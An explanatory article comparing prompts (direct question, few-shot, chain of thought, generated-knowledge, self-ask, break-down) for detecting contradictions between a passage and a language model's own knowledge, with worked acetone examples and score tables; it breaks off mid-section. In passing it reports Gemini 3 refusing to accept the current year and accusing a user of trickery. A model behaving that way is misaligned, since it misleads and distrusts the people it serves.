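# Prompts that detect contradictions between a passage and a language model's own answer: self-ask, break-down and generated-knowledge prompting compared

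## What does it mean for a passage to contradict a model's own answer, and how is detection tested?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. After training, it can state many facts without consulting a document. Researchers call this its *parametric knowledge*, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Often the model's prompt also includes text it can use to answer, such as a report the user pasted in or web pages a search tool fetched. Papers usually call this text the "context", but *passage* is plainer. A *knowledge conflict* arises when the passage and the model's parametric knowledge disagree.

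A developer can ask a model to look for such conflicts. The simplest prompt asks whether the passage contradicts what the model knows. Other prompts divide the task into steps. A self-ask prompt has the model write follow-up questions and answer them, a break-down prompt has it check the passage sentence by sentence, and generated-knowledge prompting has it write down what it knows before it judges. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, is the main direct comparison of these prompts. Its experiments mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind the ChatGPT of the time. Today's models are far better, so its scores are out of date. The details of the test still matter, because any claim that one prompt detects more contradictions than another depends on what counted as a detection.

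### An out-of-date pope

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May. A model whose training data stops in June 2024 will answer "Francis" when someone asks who the pope is. If its prompt includes a news story about Leo XIV, the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. This is called a knowledge conflict.

This happened to real users. In October 2025 ChatGPT told a reporter that there had never been a Pope Leo XIV and changed its answer only when the reporter asked it to search the web, according to the National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI*. Another case appears in the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU's) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded chatbot answers to news questions. Microsoft's Copilot named Francis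 as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death without noting the contradiction. The name appears to have come from the model's memory and the date from the web page Copilot cited, but nobody can be sure because the journalists saw only the output.

Here the passage was right and the model's memory was out of date, but it can just as well be the other way round. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), traces such conflicts to two main causes: the world has changed since training, or somebody has put false information where the system will read it. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, built a test around the threat of planted falsehoods, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign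 propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which fetches documents and has a model answer from them, can err by relying too much on either the documents or the model's memory. It will repeat planted falsehoods if it always follows the documents, and it gains little from fetching them if it always follows memory. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the word "compliance" for cases where the model gives the passage's answer even though its own answer was different. The alternative, resolution, means detecting that the two answers differ and then deciding between them.

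### Detecting a conflict and deciding who is right

Prompts like those Wang and colleagues compared only detect knowledge conflicts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write code, formally defines such a conflict. A prompt consists of a context *c* and a query *q*. The model's parametric knowledge about *q* is M(*q*), its response to the query alone. A knowledge conflict occurs when *c* contradicts M(*q*).

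Whether a passage contradicts a model's answer does not depend on which of them is true. The story about Leo XIV conflicts with "Francis", and so would a forged story about an invented pope. A model can also detect a contradiction and then choose the wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3, which had no training data from after 2024, refused to accept that the year was 2025 when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes it accusing Karpathy of trickery until it got access to current information. Gemini 3 was wrong about the year, but it had successfully detected the contradiction. Wang and colleagues do not favour either source by default. They would favour the passage where knowledge has changed, the model's memory where someone may be interfering maliciously, and neither where the matter is one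 of opinion.

The definition also makes a conflict specific to one model. A story about Pope Leo XIV contradicts a model trained up to mid-2024 but agrees with one trained a year later. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that anyone who borrows a set of test passages must first select the items that match what the tested model knows.

M(*q*) is the model's closed-book answer, given in a separate call that contains the question but no passage. Many detection prompts instead ask for the model's own belief while the passage is already in the prompt. This yields only a *reported* memory answer, which the passage may have influenced. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* acknowledges that its own procedure collects memory answers in this way.

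Two related problems have similar names. In the first, which Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict, passages contradict each other. In principle, a reader could find such a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, since both claims are in the text. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tests this skill with 5,781 samples, but its results do not show whether a model can check a passage against its memory. The second problem is intra-memory conflict, where a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording. This complicates the definition above, because M(*q*) is then no longer a single answer. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, expects it mostly for facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint.

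### How Wang and colleagues built their test

Testing detection requires passages that certainly contradict the model and passages that certainly do not. To create them, Wang and colleagues started by asking the model for 20 domains of knowledge, such as computer science, then for 10 fields in each domain and 50 entities (people, things or concepts) in each field. After removing duplicates, they had 9,083 entities. They preferred this method to using an existing list because a model has probably learned something about the things it can name unprompted.

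For every entity they then gave the instruction "Give me some context about {entity} in 50 words", with no other text to draw on, and stored the reply as the model's parametric knowledge. A second version of each description, with a change in it, became the conflicting passage. They made the change in one of two ways:

- *Entity substitution* (3,080 items). Software for recognising names looked through the description for a person, organisation, location, date, quantity or rank. The researchers picked one at random and replaced it wherever it occurred with another of the same type from the same domain, so that a person gave way to a person and a date to a date.
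- *Entity shuffling* (6,003 items). Where the software found nothing of the sort, they replaced the subject of the whole description with another subject from the same domain.

In one example from their prompts, a passage describes acetamide as the simplest amide derived from acetic acid, a white crystalline solid that laboratories use as a solvent. Shuffling keeps the sentences but changes their subject to acetone, which is a colourless liquid and not an amide.

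The mix of methods varies widely by domain. Substitution produced 449 of the 451 history items, while shuffling produced 380 of the 427 linguistics items. A difference in scores between two domains may therefore depend as much on how the researchers made the errors as on the model's knowledge of the subjects.

The test also assumes that one 50-word reply shows what the model knows. Wang and colleagues checked part of this by having GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 600 of their questions again with a higher randomness setting. The new answers matched the original exactly in 148 cases and were synonyms of it in 391; the other 61 were invalid or incorrect. So the model's answers were mostly consistent, though a consistent answer can still be wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, use a stricter method. They start from exam-style questions with known answers and keep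 only those that every model in their study gets right at least 80% of the time without a document. Of 142 usable questions, 86 met this standard. They also build each false document around the most plausible wrong answer, whereas Wang and colleagues used a random entity from the same domain, so the older test probably contains more errors that are easy to spot.

### Two tasks, two questions

In the first task, *whole-passage detection*, the model receives one description, either original or altered, and the question "Does the given context conflict with what you know? Yes/No". The right answer is yes for the altered version and no for the original.

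Readers rarely care about a whole passage. A wrong melting point, for example, doesn't matter to someone asking where chemists use a compound. In the second task, *question-level detection*, the model gets a passage and a question about its subject matter, and the instruction adds "regarding the answer to the question" after "what you know". An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote two questions for each item. One had to have the swapped entity as its only answer, and the other had to be unrelated to that entity.

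Two passages and two questions give four pairings, and only one of them is a conflict. With the acetamide example, and a solvent question made up to complete it, they look like this:

| Passage | Question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original (acetamide) | What is the simplest amide derived from acetic acid? | No |
| Original (acetamide) | Where do people use the compound as a solvent? | No |
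| Altered (acetone) | What is the simplest amide derived from acetic acid? | **Yes** |
| Altered (acetone) | Where do people use the compound as a solvent? | No |

The last row is the hard case. The passage contains an error, but the model should not flag it because the question is not about it. A model that has learned only to detect whether a passage contains an error will produce a false positive here.

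The labels also look weakest in that row. Substitution changes only one detail of the description, so it is easy to write a question that the change doesn't affect. Shuffling changes the subject of every sentence, which makes such a question harder to write. Suppose the second question had asked whether the compound is a solid or a liquid. The altered passage describes acetone as a white solid, so a model whose own answer is "liquid" could reasonably report a conflict, even though the scheme expects "no". Two thirds of the items come from shuffling. It is hard to say how many of them have this flaw, but some of the "false alarms" on this task may well be correct.

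### Counting hits and false alarms

Wang and colleagues score both tasks with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of the model's flags that are right. *Recall* is the share of real conflicts that it flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a prompt with excellent precision but hardly any recall still gets a low F1.

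One side experiment used two-step questions about celebrities. Asked directly, with no examples in the prompt, the model correctly flagged 147 conflicts, raised 73 false alarms and missed 225 conflicts. Its precision was therefore 0.67 (147 of 220 flags), its recall 0.40 (147 of 372 conflicts) and its F1 0.50.

How good an F1 score is depends on how common conflicts are in the test. In whole-passage detection, half the passages conflict, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. In question-level detection, the same program would have an F1 of 0.40 if the four pairings occurred equally often. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore worse than always answering "yes" in whole-passage detection, but slightly better in question-level detection.

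Augenstein, whose group compared artificial test sets with evidence gathered for actual fact-checking, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in the text a search retrieves. When conflicts are rare, the same detector has lower precision. For example, suppose a hypothetical detector catches 70% of conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of clean passages. If half of 1,000 passages conflict, it makes 350 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.88. If only 20 of the 1,000 conflict, it makes 14 correct flags and 98 false ones, and precision drops to 0.13. Recall and the rate of false alarms on clean passages therefore carry over from a balanced test to ordinary use much better than precision or F1 do.

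Wang and colleagues also accept a response only if it both gives the correct verdict and follows the prompt's format. A response that identifies the acetone error and explains it well gets no credit if its layout is wrong. Low recall can therefore result from missed conflicts or from formatting errors, and a long, elaborate template gives the model more chances to make formatting errors.

### How good are the labels?

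An altered description may not contradict the original. If the original calls someone the chief scientist of an organisation and the altered version gives that title to someone else, both can be true, since an organisation may have several chief scientists. Wang and colleagues had five annotators check for this. The annotators found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the whole-passage items and 83.5% of the question-level items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.51, which the researchers call moderate. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

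These figures put a ceiling on the scores. If the annotators are right and the items they saw are typical, a detector that flags every clear conflict and nothing else would have a recall of about 0.96 on whole passages and 0.84 at the question level, with an F1 of 0.98 and 0.91. The ceiling has little effect on whole-passage scores. At the question level, about one conflict in six is doubtful, so a gap of a few hundredths between two prompts could come from how the model happens to classify the doubtful items under each prompt.

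Deliberately inserting conflicts can produce cleaner labels. *ConflictRAG* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert conflicts into a set of 500 question-and-answer samples. A human check of 100 samples found that 91% of the insertions had worked, with a kappa of 0.83. However, the set is far smaller, and the paper uses it only to supplement other benchmarks, partly because conflicts generated by a model on request may contain recognizable artifacts.

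## How does each prompt work, step by step?

The prompts differ in what the model writes before it gives its verdict. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the prompt and what the model has already written. A model that has to reply "yes" or "no" at once must do all its checking in the computation that produces that one word. If it first writes, for example, that acetone is a liquid, it can use that sentence to reach its verdict.

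The acetone passage is a convenient test case, because Wang and colleagues used it in most of their worked examples. It has three sentences:

1. Acetone is an organic compound, and the simplest amide derived from acetic acid.
2. It is a white crystalline solid that dissolves in water and serves as a laboratory solvent.
3. It goes into pharmaceuticals, dyes and plastics.

For question-level detection, the question is which compound is the simplest amide derived from acetic acid. The passage gives "acetone", which is a ketone. A well-informed model would answer "acetamide", the correct compound, from memory.

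Wang and colleagues wrote the answers in these examples themselves and put them in the prompts for the model to imitate. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not always follow them.

### The direct question and few-shot prompts

The direct question, or zero-shot prompt, contains only the material for the task and the yes-or-no question about a conflict. The correct reply to the acetone example is "Yes" in both tasks. Since the model writes nothing else, a reader cannot tell which facts it compared, or whether it compared any before answering "No".

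A few-shot prompt adds solved examples before the passage. Wang and colleagues gave four, drawn from different fields and from both ways of creating errors, with a balance of conflicts and non-conflicts. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, an uneven mix of labels can bias a model towards the more common one, and on some tasks changing only the order of the examples has moved accuracy from below 50% to above 90%. In question-level detection, however, only one of the four pairings of passage and question is a conflict, so an even mix suggests to the model that conflicts are twice as common as they are.

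Few-shot examples show the model roughly what counts as a conflict, but not how to find one. The remaining prompts also contain worked examples, but these have more text between the passage and the verdict.

### Chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting began with arithmetic word problems. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that models did much better on these problems when the example in the prompt included the intermediate steps as well as the final number.

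For whole-passage detection, the worked example splits the passage into small facts and counts the mismatches. The model goes through what it knows about acetone:

- It is an organic compound.
- It is a ketone, not an amide.
- It is a colourless liquid, not a white solid.
- It dissolves in water.
- It is a common solvent.
- It goes into acrylic plastics, polycarbonates and epoxy resins, not dyes.

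Three of these facts disagree with the passage, and three is more than zero, so the answer is "Yes".

The mismatch over dyes is doubtful, because acetone's use in epoxy resins does not rule out a use in dyes. The example therefore teaches the model to treat a use missing from its own answer as a contradiction. In their four-step prompt, described below, Wang and colleagues mark the same sentence about dyes as free of conflict. Their prompts differ in their standards of contradiction as well as their steps, so comparing scores does not separate the effects of the two.

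The chain is much shorter for question-level detection. The model writes that the answer is acetone according to the passage and acetamide according to its own knowledge, then concludes that the two conflict.

Wang and colleagues also ran chain of thought with self-consistency. They sampled five responses with some randomness (a "temperature" of 0.7) and took the majority verdict. Their other prompts, apart from generated-knowledge prompting, ran at temperature 0, which makes the model produce its most probable wording. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* covers reasoning tests in which self-consistency typically added 10 to 20 percentage points to chain of thought. Self-consistency helps when a model's mistakes vary between attempts. If the model makes the same mistake in three of the five responses, that mistake becomes the majority verdict.

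### Generated-knowledge prompting

Generated-knowledge prompting (GKP) comes from research on commonsense reasoning. Giving a model relevant facts could help it answer questions about everyday objects, but this usually required a database that covered the subject, and often extra training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, used a language model to generate the facts instead.

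In one example of generated-knowledge prompting, a model has to fill in the number in "penguins have ___ wings". First, a model writes a relevant statement, such as that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. Then a model reads the statement and the question, and gives an answer. The same model can do both steps, though the researchers mostly had GPT-3 write the statements and other models answer.

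They generated up to 20 statements for each question. The answering model then tried the question once with each statement and once with none, and they kept the answer in which it had the most confidence on any single attempt. If *k*ₘ is the *m*-th statement and *k*₀ is blank, the chosen answer is the *a* that maximises

max over *m* of P(*a* | *k*ₘ, *q*)

A single persuasive statement can therefore decide the answer. On a test of numerical common sense, the method raised the accuracy of a model called T5 from 64% to 72%, but it could also mislead the model. Human judges rated a sample of statements that had changed an answer for better or worse, and found 83% factually correct and 13% harmful.

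Liu and colleagues required each example statement in their prompts to help with the question without answering it, because they wanted to turn a guess into reasoning. "Penguins have two wings" would be a poor example for a question about how many wings penguins have, because it gives the answer.

Wang and colleagues broke this rule because their version compares the generated knowledge with the passage, so the knowledge has to contain an answer. For question-level detection, the first call contains only the question about the simplest amide, and the model writes that the compound is called acetamide. The second call contains the passage, the question and this statement, and the model replies "Yes". They also replaced the selection by confidence with a majority vote over five sampled responses.

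A false statement can ruin a commonsense answer. When the goal is to detect knowledge conflicts, the harmful error is a statement, true or false, that differs from the model's usual answer.

Whole-passage detection has no question to put in the first call, so Wang and colleagues put the passage there and had the model write some knowledge about its main entity. Their printed example uses the correct passage about acetamide. The generated knowledge mostly repeats the passage, saying that acetamide is a white crystalline solid, the simplest amide of acetic acid and a laboratory solvent, and adds little beyond a chemical formula. The verdict is "No". Given the acetone passage, which says that acetone is a white solid, the model should write that it is a colourless liquid. But the acetamide example shows knowledge that repeats the passage, which could lead the model to repeat the error. Other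 examples in the prompt may have offset this.

Later researchers have kept the version that starts from the question. Huo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-Act*, used GKP for multiple-choice questions accompanied by misleading evidence. In the first call, they give the model only the question. In the second, they present the evidence and the model's "own knowledge" under separate headings, state that the two may conflict, and instruct the model to work out which is more reliable. The prompt therefore mentions a possible conflict before the model has compared anything. The additional text also makes GKP more expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost about $0.012 per question, twice as much as chain of thought.

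### Self-ask

Some questions require two facts. To say when the author of *Emma* was born, a model has to know that Jane Austen wrote the book and that Austen was born in 1775. It may answer a question about each fact correctly and still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022) call the share of such cases the "compositionality gap" and measure it in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* reports that larger models in the GPT-3 family recalled more facts but that the gap did not shrink.

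Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, in which the model first decides whether it needs to ask follow-up questions. If so, it writes and answers them one at a time, then answers the original question. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. Self-ask beat chain of thought by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-step questions. *IterCOMP* (2026) places self-ask at the start of a line of work on systems that alternate between reasoning, searching and reviewing their own output, choosing each search as they go.

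Wang and colleagues kept the format but gave the follow-up questions another job. Instead of splitting a question into parts, they put the same question to two sources. For question-level detection, the worked example goes like this:

1. What is the answer according to the passage? Acetone.
2. What is the answer according to what the model knows? Acetamide.
3. Do these two answers directly contradict each other? Yes.

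The final answer is "Yes". The model does all of this in one call. The prompt ends with "Follow up:", so in principle the model writes its own questions, but the worked example already supplies them. In a response that Wang and colleagues print, GPT-3.5-Turbo copied all three word for word. The model therefore no longer has to work out what to ask, as it did in the original method.

Whole-passage detection uses only two follow-up questions. The first is "What is acetone?" The model answers from memory that it is a colourless, flammable liquid with a strong, sweet smell, found in paints, varnishes and nail polish removers. The second is whether this description and the passage directly contradict each other. They do, because the passage describes acetone as a white solid and the model describes it as a liquid. The example does not mention the false claim that acetone is an amide, because one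 contradiction is enough.

This version can only catch an error in a detail that the model's short description mentions. If the passage gave the wrong year for a discovery or the wrong name for a chemist, the answer to "What is acetone?" would probably not include the correct detail, so there would be nothing to compare. GKP has the same limitation on whole passages. Chain of thought starts from the passage's own claims, so it at least reaches each of them. Self-ask avoids the problem at the question level because its follow-up questions are about the exact detail at issue. This may partly explain why it did best in question-level detection but not on whole passages.

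### Break-down

Wang and colleagues credit self-ask and GKP to earlier papers but cite none for break-down prompting, in which the model judges one sentence at a time and then combines its verdicts. Their whole-passage example again uses the correct acetamide text. The model counts three sentences, finds no conflict in each one, and concludes "No". On the acetone passage, the same routine should run as follows:

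1. Acetone is an organic compound but not an amide, so the first sentence conflicts.
2. Acetone is a liquid, so the second sentence conflicts.
3. Acetone does go into plastics and pharmaceuticals, so the third sentence may pass.

One conflict would be enough for a "Yes".

The advantage is that the model considers every sentence. But the example contains very little checking. For each sentence, the model writes "Based on what I know", repeats the sentence almost unchanged, and says there is no conflict. A model can follow that pattern just as easily with a false sentence. The method also has trouble with errors that appear only when sentences are combined. If one sentence gives a chemist's year of birth and another gives the chemist's age at the time of a discovery, each may look plausible while the two together imply the wrong date.

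For question-level detection, the model looks for the sentence that contains the answer. It finds the answer, acetone, in the first sentence. Its answer from memory is acetamide, so the two conflict. The model then writes that it need not consider the other sentences and gives its final answer, "Yes".

The model stops as soon as it finds an answer, whether or not that answer conflicts with its memory. If the first sentence had agreed with its memory, the model would have stopped there too and answered "No". This does little harm in the test, because Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen name everywhere in the passage. But a real document can give both an old answer and a new one. Suppose a news report opens with last year's unemployment rate and gives the new rate in the fifth paragraph. A model that stops at the first figure will find that the old rate matches its memory and miss the new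 one.

### The four-step prompt for whole passages

Wang and colleagues also designed two prompts of their own, one for each task. Their whole-passage prompt combines the generated description from GKP with the sentence-by-sentence check from break-down:

1. *Write down some knowledge about the main entity.* The model describes acetone as a colourless, flammable liquid used in paints, varnishes, nail polish removers, plastics, fibres and pharmaceuticals.
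2. *Find the sentences that this knowledge can verify.* The model picks the sentence about the white solid and the one about pharmaceuticals, dyes and plastics. It quotes each of them next to the piece of knowledge that bears on it.
3. *Judge each of those sentences.* The white solid conflicts with the colourless liquid. The sentence about industrial uses does not conflict.
4. *Judge the remaining sentences against everything the model knows.* Only the opening sentence is left. Acetone is an organic compound but not an amide, so there is a conflict.

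The passage's central error is in its opening sentence, which reaches step 4, the last step, only because the description in step 1 doesn't say what family of compounds acetone belongs to. Without step 4, the prompt would miss the same kind of error that self-ask misses. The researchers intended this step for the vaguer sentences, after the model had checked the ones it could against written text.

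The drawback is that the model has to produce a lot of text in a fixed layout in one call. The worked example ends with the "yes" for the last sentence and has no final line that combines the verdicts, so the model has to infer that a single conflict is enough.

### Answer, extract, compare

For question-level detection, Wang and colleagues list their own prompt only as "Ours". "Answer-extract-compare" describes its steps better:

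1. *Disregard the passage and answer the question from memory.* Acetamide.
2. *Find the sentences in the passage that can answer the question.* The model quotes the opening sentence and explains that the question is about the simplest amide derived from acetic acid.
3. *Extract the answer from those sentences alone.* Acetone.
4. *Compare the answers from steps 1 and 3.* They differ, so there is a conflict.

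If the model finds no suitable sentence in step 2, step 3 changes: it reports that there is no conflict and stops.

That rule makes sense because a passage that does not address the question cannot contradict the model's answer to it, and search engines return many irrelevant passages. But the model will also answer "No" if it misses a relevant sentence. In this test, that is the likelier explanation for many of the "No" answers, because half of the questions ask about the swapped entity, so the passage should contain a relevant sentence. Some of the other questions may be unrelated to the passage, and for those the rule gives the right result.

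Quoting the sentence makes such mistakes easier to trace, because a reader can see whether the model chose the wrong sentence or misread the right one. Self-ask doesn't show which sentence a wrong passage answer came from.

This prompt is easy to confuse with another that Wang and colleagues wrote for a third task, in which the model gives both answers and no verdict. The other prompt first has the model answer from the passage. It then instructs the model to disregard the passage, and repeats the question before requesting an answer from memory. Wang and colleagues repeated the question because models tend to lose track of information over long stretches of text. Huo and colleagues adapted this two-answer prompt for their multiple-choice questions under the name "Comparative", so their scores for "Comparative" don't measure the performance of answer-extract-compare.

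### What the model has read before it answers from memory

The table lists the main design choices. "Comes first" refers to whether the model first writes what it knows or what the passage states.

| Prompt | Task | Calls | Passage in view when the model consults memory? | Comes first | Quotes sentences? | How the model reaches its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, few-shot | Both | 1 | Yes | Writes neither | No | In one word |
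| Chain of thought | Whole passage | 1 | Yes | Memory | No | Counts mismatches; more than zero means "yes" |
| Chain of thought | Question | 1 | Yes | Passage | No | Compares two answers |
| GKP | Whole passage | 2 | Yes | Memory | No | In one word, after reading its own knowledge |
| GKP | Question | 2 | **No** | Memory | No | In one word, after reading its own knowledge |
| Self-ask | Whole passage | 1 | Yes | Memory | No | Asks whether two descriptions directly contradict |
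| Self-ask | Question | 1 | Yes | Passage | No | Asks whether two answers directly contradict |
| Break-down | Whole passage | 1 | Yes | Memory, for each sentence | Repeats them loosely | Any conflicting sentence means "yes" |
| Break-down | Question | 1 | Yes | Passage | No, but identifies one | Compares at the first sentence with an answer, then stops |
| Four-step | Whole passage | 1 | Yes | Memory | Yes | Any conflicting sentence means "yes" |
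| Answer-extract-compare | Question | 1 | Yes | Memory | Yes | Compares two answers; no relevant sentence means "no" |

At the question level, three of these prompts obtain the same two answers under different conditions: *m*, the model's answer from memory, and *e*, the answer it extracts from the passage. Let *c* be the passage and *q* the question. P(*m* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes *m* when given only the question.

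- Self-ask: first *e* from P(*e* | *c*, *q*), then *m* from P(*m* | *c*, *q*, *e*).
- Answer-extract-compare: first *m* from P(*m* | *c*, *q*), then *e* from P(*e* | *c*, *q*, *m*).
- GKP: *m* from P(*m* | *q*), then the verdict from P(verdict | *c*, *q*, *m*).

Of the three, only GKP collects the closed-book answer, M(*q*), which the definition of a knowledge conflict depends on. In self-ask, the model turns to its own knowledge after reading the passage and writing "acetone" as an answer, and both can influence what it says next. In answer-extract-compare, the model gives its own answer before extracting the passage's, so the extracted answer can't influence it. The passage still can, because it remains in the prompt even though the model is told to disregard it.

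If the passage does sway the model, the error is hard to see because only the first step goes wrong. The model writes "acetone" as its own belief and compares it with the "acetone" in the passage. The two match, so the model wrongly reports that there is no contradiction.

GKP avoids this at the question level, but the model never writes down the passage's answer, so it has to find that answer and compare it with its own within a one-word response. A developer could combine the strengths of both prompts by getting the memory answer in a separate call, then having the model extract the passage's answer and compare the two. Huo and colleagues' method, Micro-Act, is close to this. It gives the model up to eight turns and a choice of actions: generate knowledge about the question in a separate call, lay out the reasoning that the evidence supports, test whether two statements conflict, or split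 a comparison into smaller ones.

Break-down always works through a passage one sentence at a time, whereas Micro-Act leaves the amount of splitting to the model. The model split comparisons in about 15% of cases when the text was under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and in about 95% when it was over 400. With GPT-4o, Micro-Act averaged 3.4 turns and 1.9 seconds per question, against 2 turns and 1.3 seconds for generated-knowledge prompting. Huo and colleagues scored Micro-Act on whether the model chose the right final answer, so their main results do not show how many contradictions it detected.

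## Which prompt catches the most contradictions, and how stable is the ranking?

No prompt did best on both tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, self-ask had the highest F1 for judging a passage against a single question. It ranked fifth of eight for judging whole passages, where the four-step prompt ranked first, followed closely by chain of thought and break-down.

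The two tables below list the published scores in order of F1. They also convert the scores into counts, because it is hard to tell from an F1 of 0.6 how many conflicts a user would miss. The starred columns are calculated from the published precision and recall and do not appear in the paper.

### Scores on whole passages

Half the passages in this task conflict with the model's knowledge, or 500 in every 1,000. A prompt with precision P and recall R catches 500 × R of these conflicts and raises 500 × R × (1 − P) / P false alarms. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are correct.

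| Prompt (GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught, of 500* | False alarms, of 500* | Accuracy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 364 | 44 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought + self-consistency | 0.998 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 322 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought | 0.998 | 0.639 | 0.779 | 320 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Break-down | 0.863 | 0.693 | 0.768 | 347 | 55 | 0.79 |
| Self-ask | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.653 | 243 | 1 | 0.74 |
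| GKP + self-consistency | 0.999 | 0.475 | 0.644 | 238 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.999 | 0.351 | 0.520 | 176 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Direct question | 0.999 | 0.144 | 0.251 | 72 | 0 | 0.57 |

When asked the direct question, GPT-3.5-Turbo missed 428 of the 500 conflicts and almost never flagged a passage that had no conflict. Wang and colleagues describe this as a tendency to declare "no conflict". Chain-of-thought prompting caught about 250 more conflicts with hardly any more false alarms, so the model must have had the knowledge to catch them. A "no" to the direct question was therefore weak evidence that the passage agreed with what the model knew.

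The four-step prompt's lead depends on using F1 as the measure. It caught 44 more conflicts than chain of thought but raised 43 more false alarms, so the two prompts made almost the same number of mistakes, about 180 in 1,000, and tie on accuracy. F1 ranks the four-step prompt higher because, unlike accuracy, it does not count passages the model correctly judges to be free of conflict.

If conflicts are rare, chain of thought is clearly the better choice. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 passages conflict and that each prompt keeps the recall and false-alarm rate it had in the test:

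- Chain of thought would catch about 13 conflicts and raise one false alarm.
- The four-step prompt would catch about 15 and raise 85.
- Break-down would catch about 14 and raise 108.

Someone who has to check every flag by hand would be unlikely to accept 84 more false alarms to catch two more conflicts, but they might if a missed error could harm a patient.

### Scores on single questions

The counts below are correct only if Wang and colleagues ran all four pairings of passage and question equally often, which would give 250 conflicts in 1,000 cases.

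| Prompt (GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught, of 250* | False alarms, of 750* | Accuracy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.621 | 119 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Few-shot | 0.395 | 0.860 | 0.541 | 215 | 329 | 0.64 |
| Answer-extract-compare | 0.718 | 0.426 | 0.535 | 107 | 42 | 0.81 |
| Chain of thought | 0.843 | 0.375 | 0.519 | 94 | 17 | 0.83 |
| Chain of thought + self-consistency | 0.875 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 92 | 13 | 0.83 |
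| GKP + self-consistency | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 125 | 121 | 0.75 |
| Break-down | 0.614 | 0.413 | 0.494 | 103 | 65 | 0.79 |
| Direct question | 0.615 | 0.151 | 0.242 | 38 | 24 | 0.76 |

GKP is no more accurate than a program that never flags a contradiction, which would have an accuracy of 0.75 because three quarters of the cases are clean. The direct question has a lower F1 than a program that flags every case, which would have an F1 of 0.40.

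Self-ask has the best F1 and accuracy of any prompt and comfortably beats both programs, but it still misses more than half of the conflicts. GKP catches slightly more conflicts than self-ask, but with nine times as many false alarms. Few-shot prompting has by far the highest recall, but only because it flags more than half of all cases.

The few-shot row is consistent with the assumption that a quarter of the cases are conflicts, although it doesn't prove it. It does show that the test wasn't balanced. If 500 of 1,000 cases were conflicts, few-shot prompting would have caught 430 of them. At a precision of 0.395, it would also have raised 659 false alarms, which is impossible with only 500 clean cases. By the same arithmetic, conflicts made up at most 43% of the cases.

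In the same row, recall under few-shot prompting was more than twice as high as precision, and the model answered "yes" in about 544 of 1,000 cases, so it leaned towards reporting a conflict. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that precision consistently exceeds recall on this task, which they take as further evidence that the model leans towards "no conflict".

At least 79 of those false alarms must involve original passages, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had written itself. Only 250 of the 750 clean cases pair an altered passage with a question about something else (section 1's hard case), so at least 79 false alarms would remain even if the model had wrongly flagged all 250. The model almost never flagged original passages in the other task, so adding a question to the prompt seems to have confused it about what to judge. The examples were half conflicts and half not, which may have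 encouraged it to answer "yes" about half the time, although it flagged only 18% of passages when given whole-passage examples with the same mix.

Making the model write out its own answer and the passage's answer before comparing them appears to reduce false alarms. Precision was 0.843 for chain of thought, 0.898 for self-ask and 0.718 for answer-extract-compare, which all do this. It was 0.615, 0.508 and 0.395 for the three prompts that end in a one-word verdict without stating the passage's answer. Break-down is an exception, with a precision of 0.614 even though its worked example states both answers.

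GKP may also raise false alarms because its first call includes the question without the passage. Another model wrote the question while looking at the passage, so it may not make sense alone. If the question is "What do factories use the compound for?", GPT-3.5-Turbo has to guess which compound is meant. It may then write down a fact about a different chemical, find that the passage doesn't match, and report a conflict. This would explain GKP's 121 false alarms, but confirming it would require checking the individual responses.

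### Why self-ask and break-down change places

Self-ask beat break-down by 0.127 in F1 on single questions and lost to it by 0.115 on whole passages. The change in recall from one task to the other suggests why:

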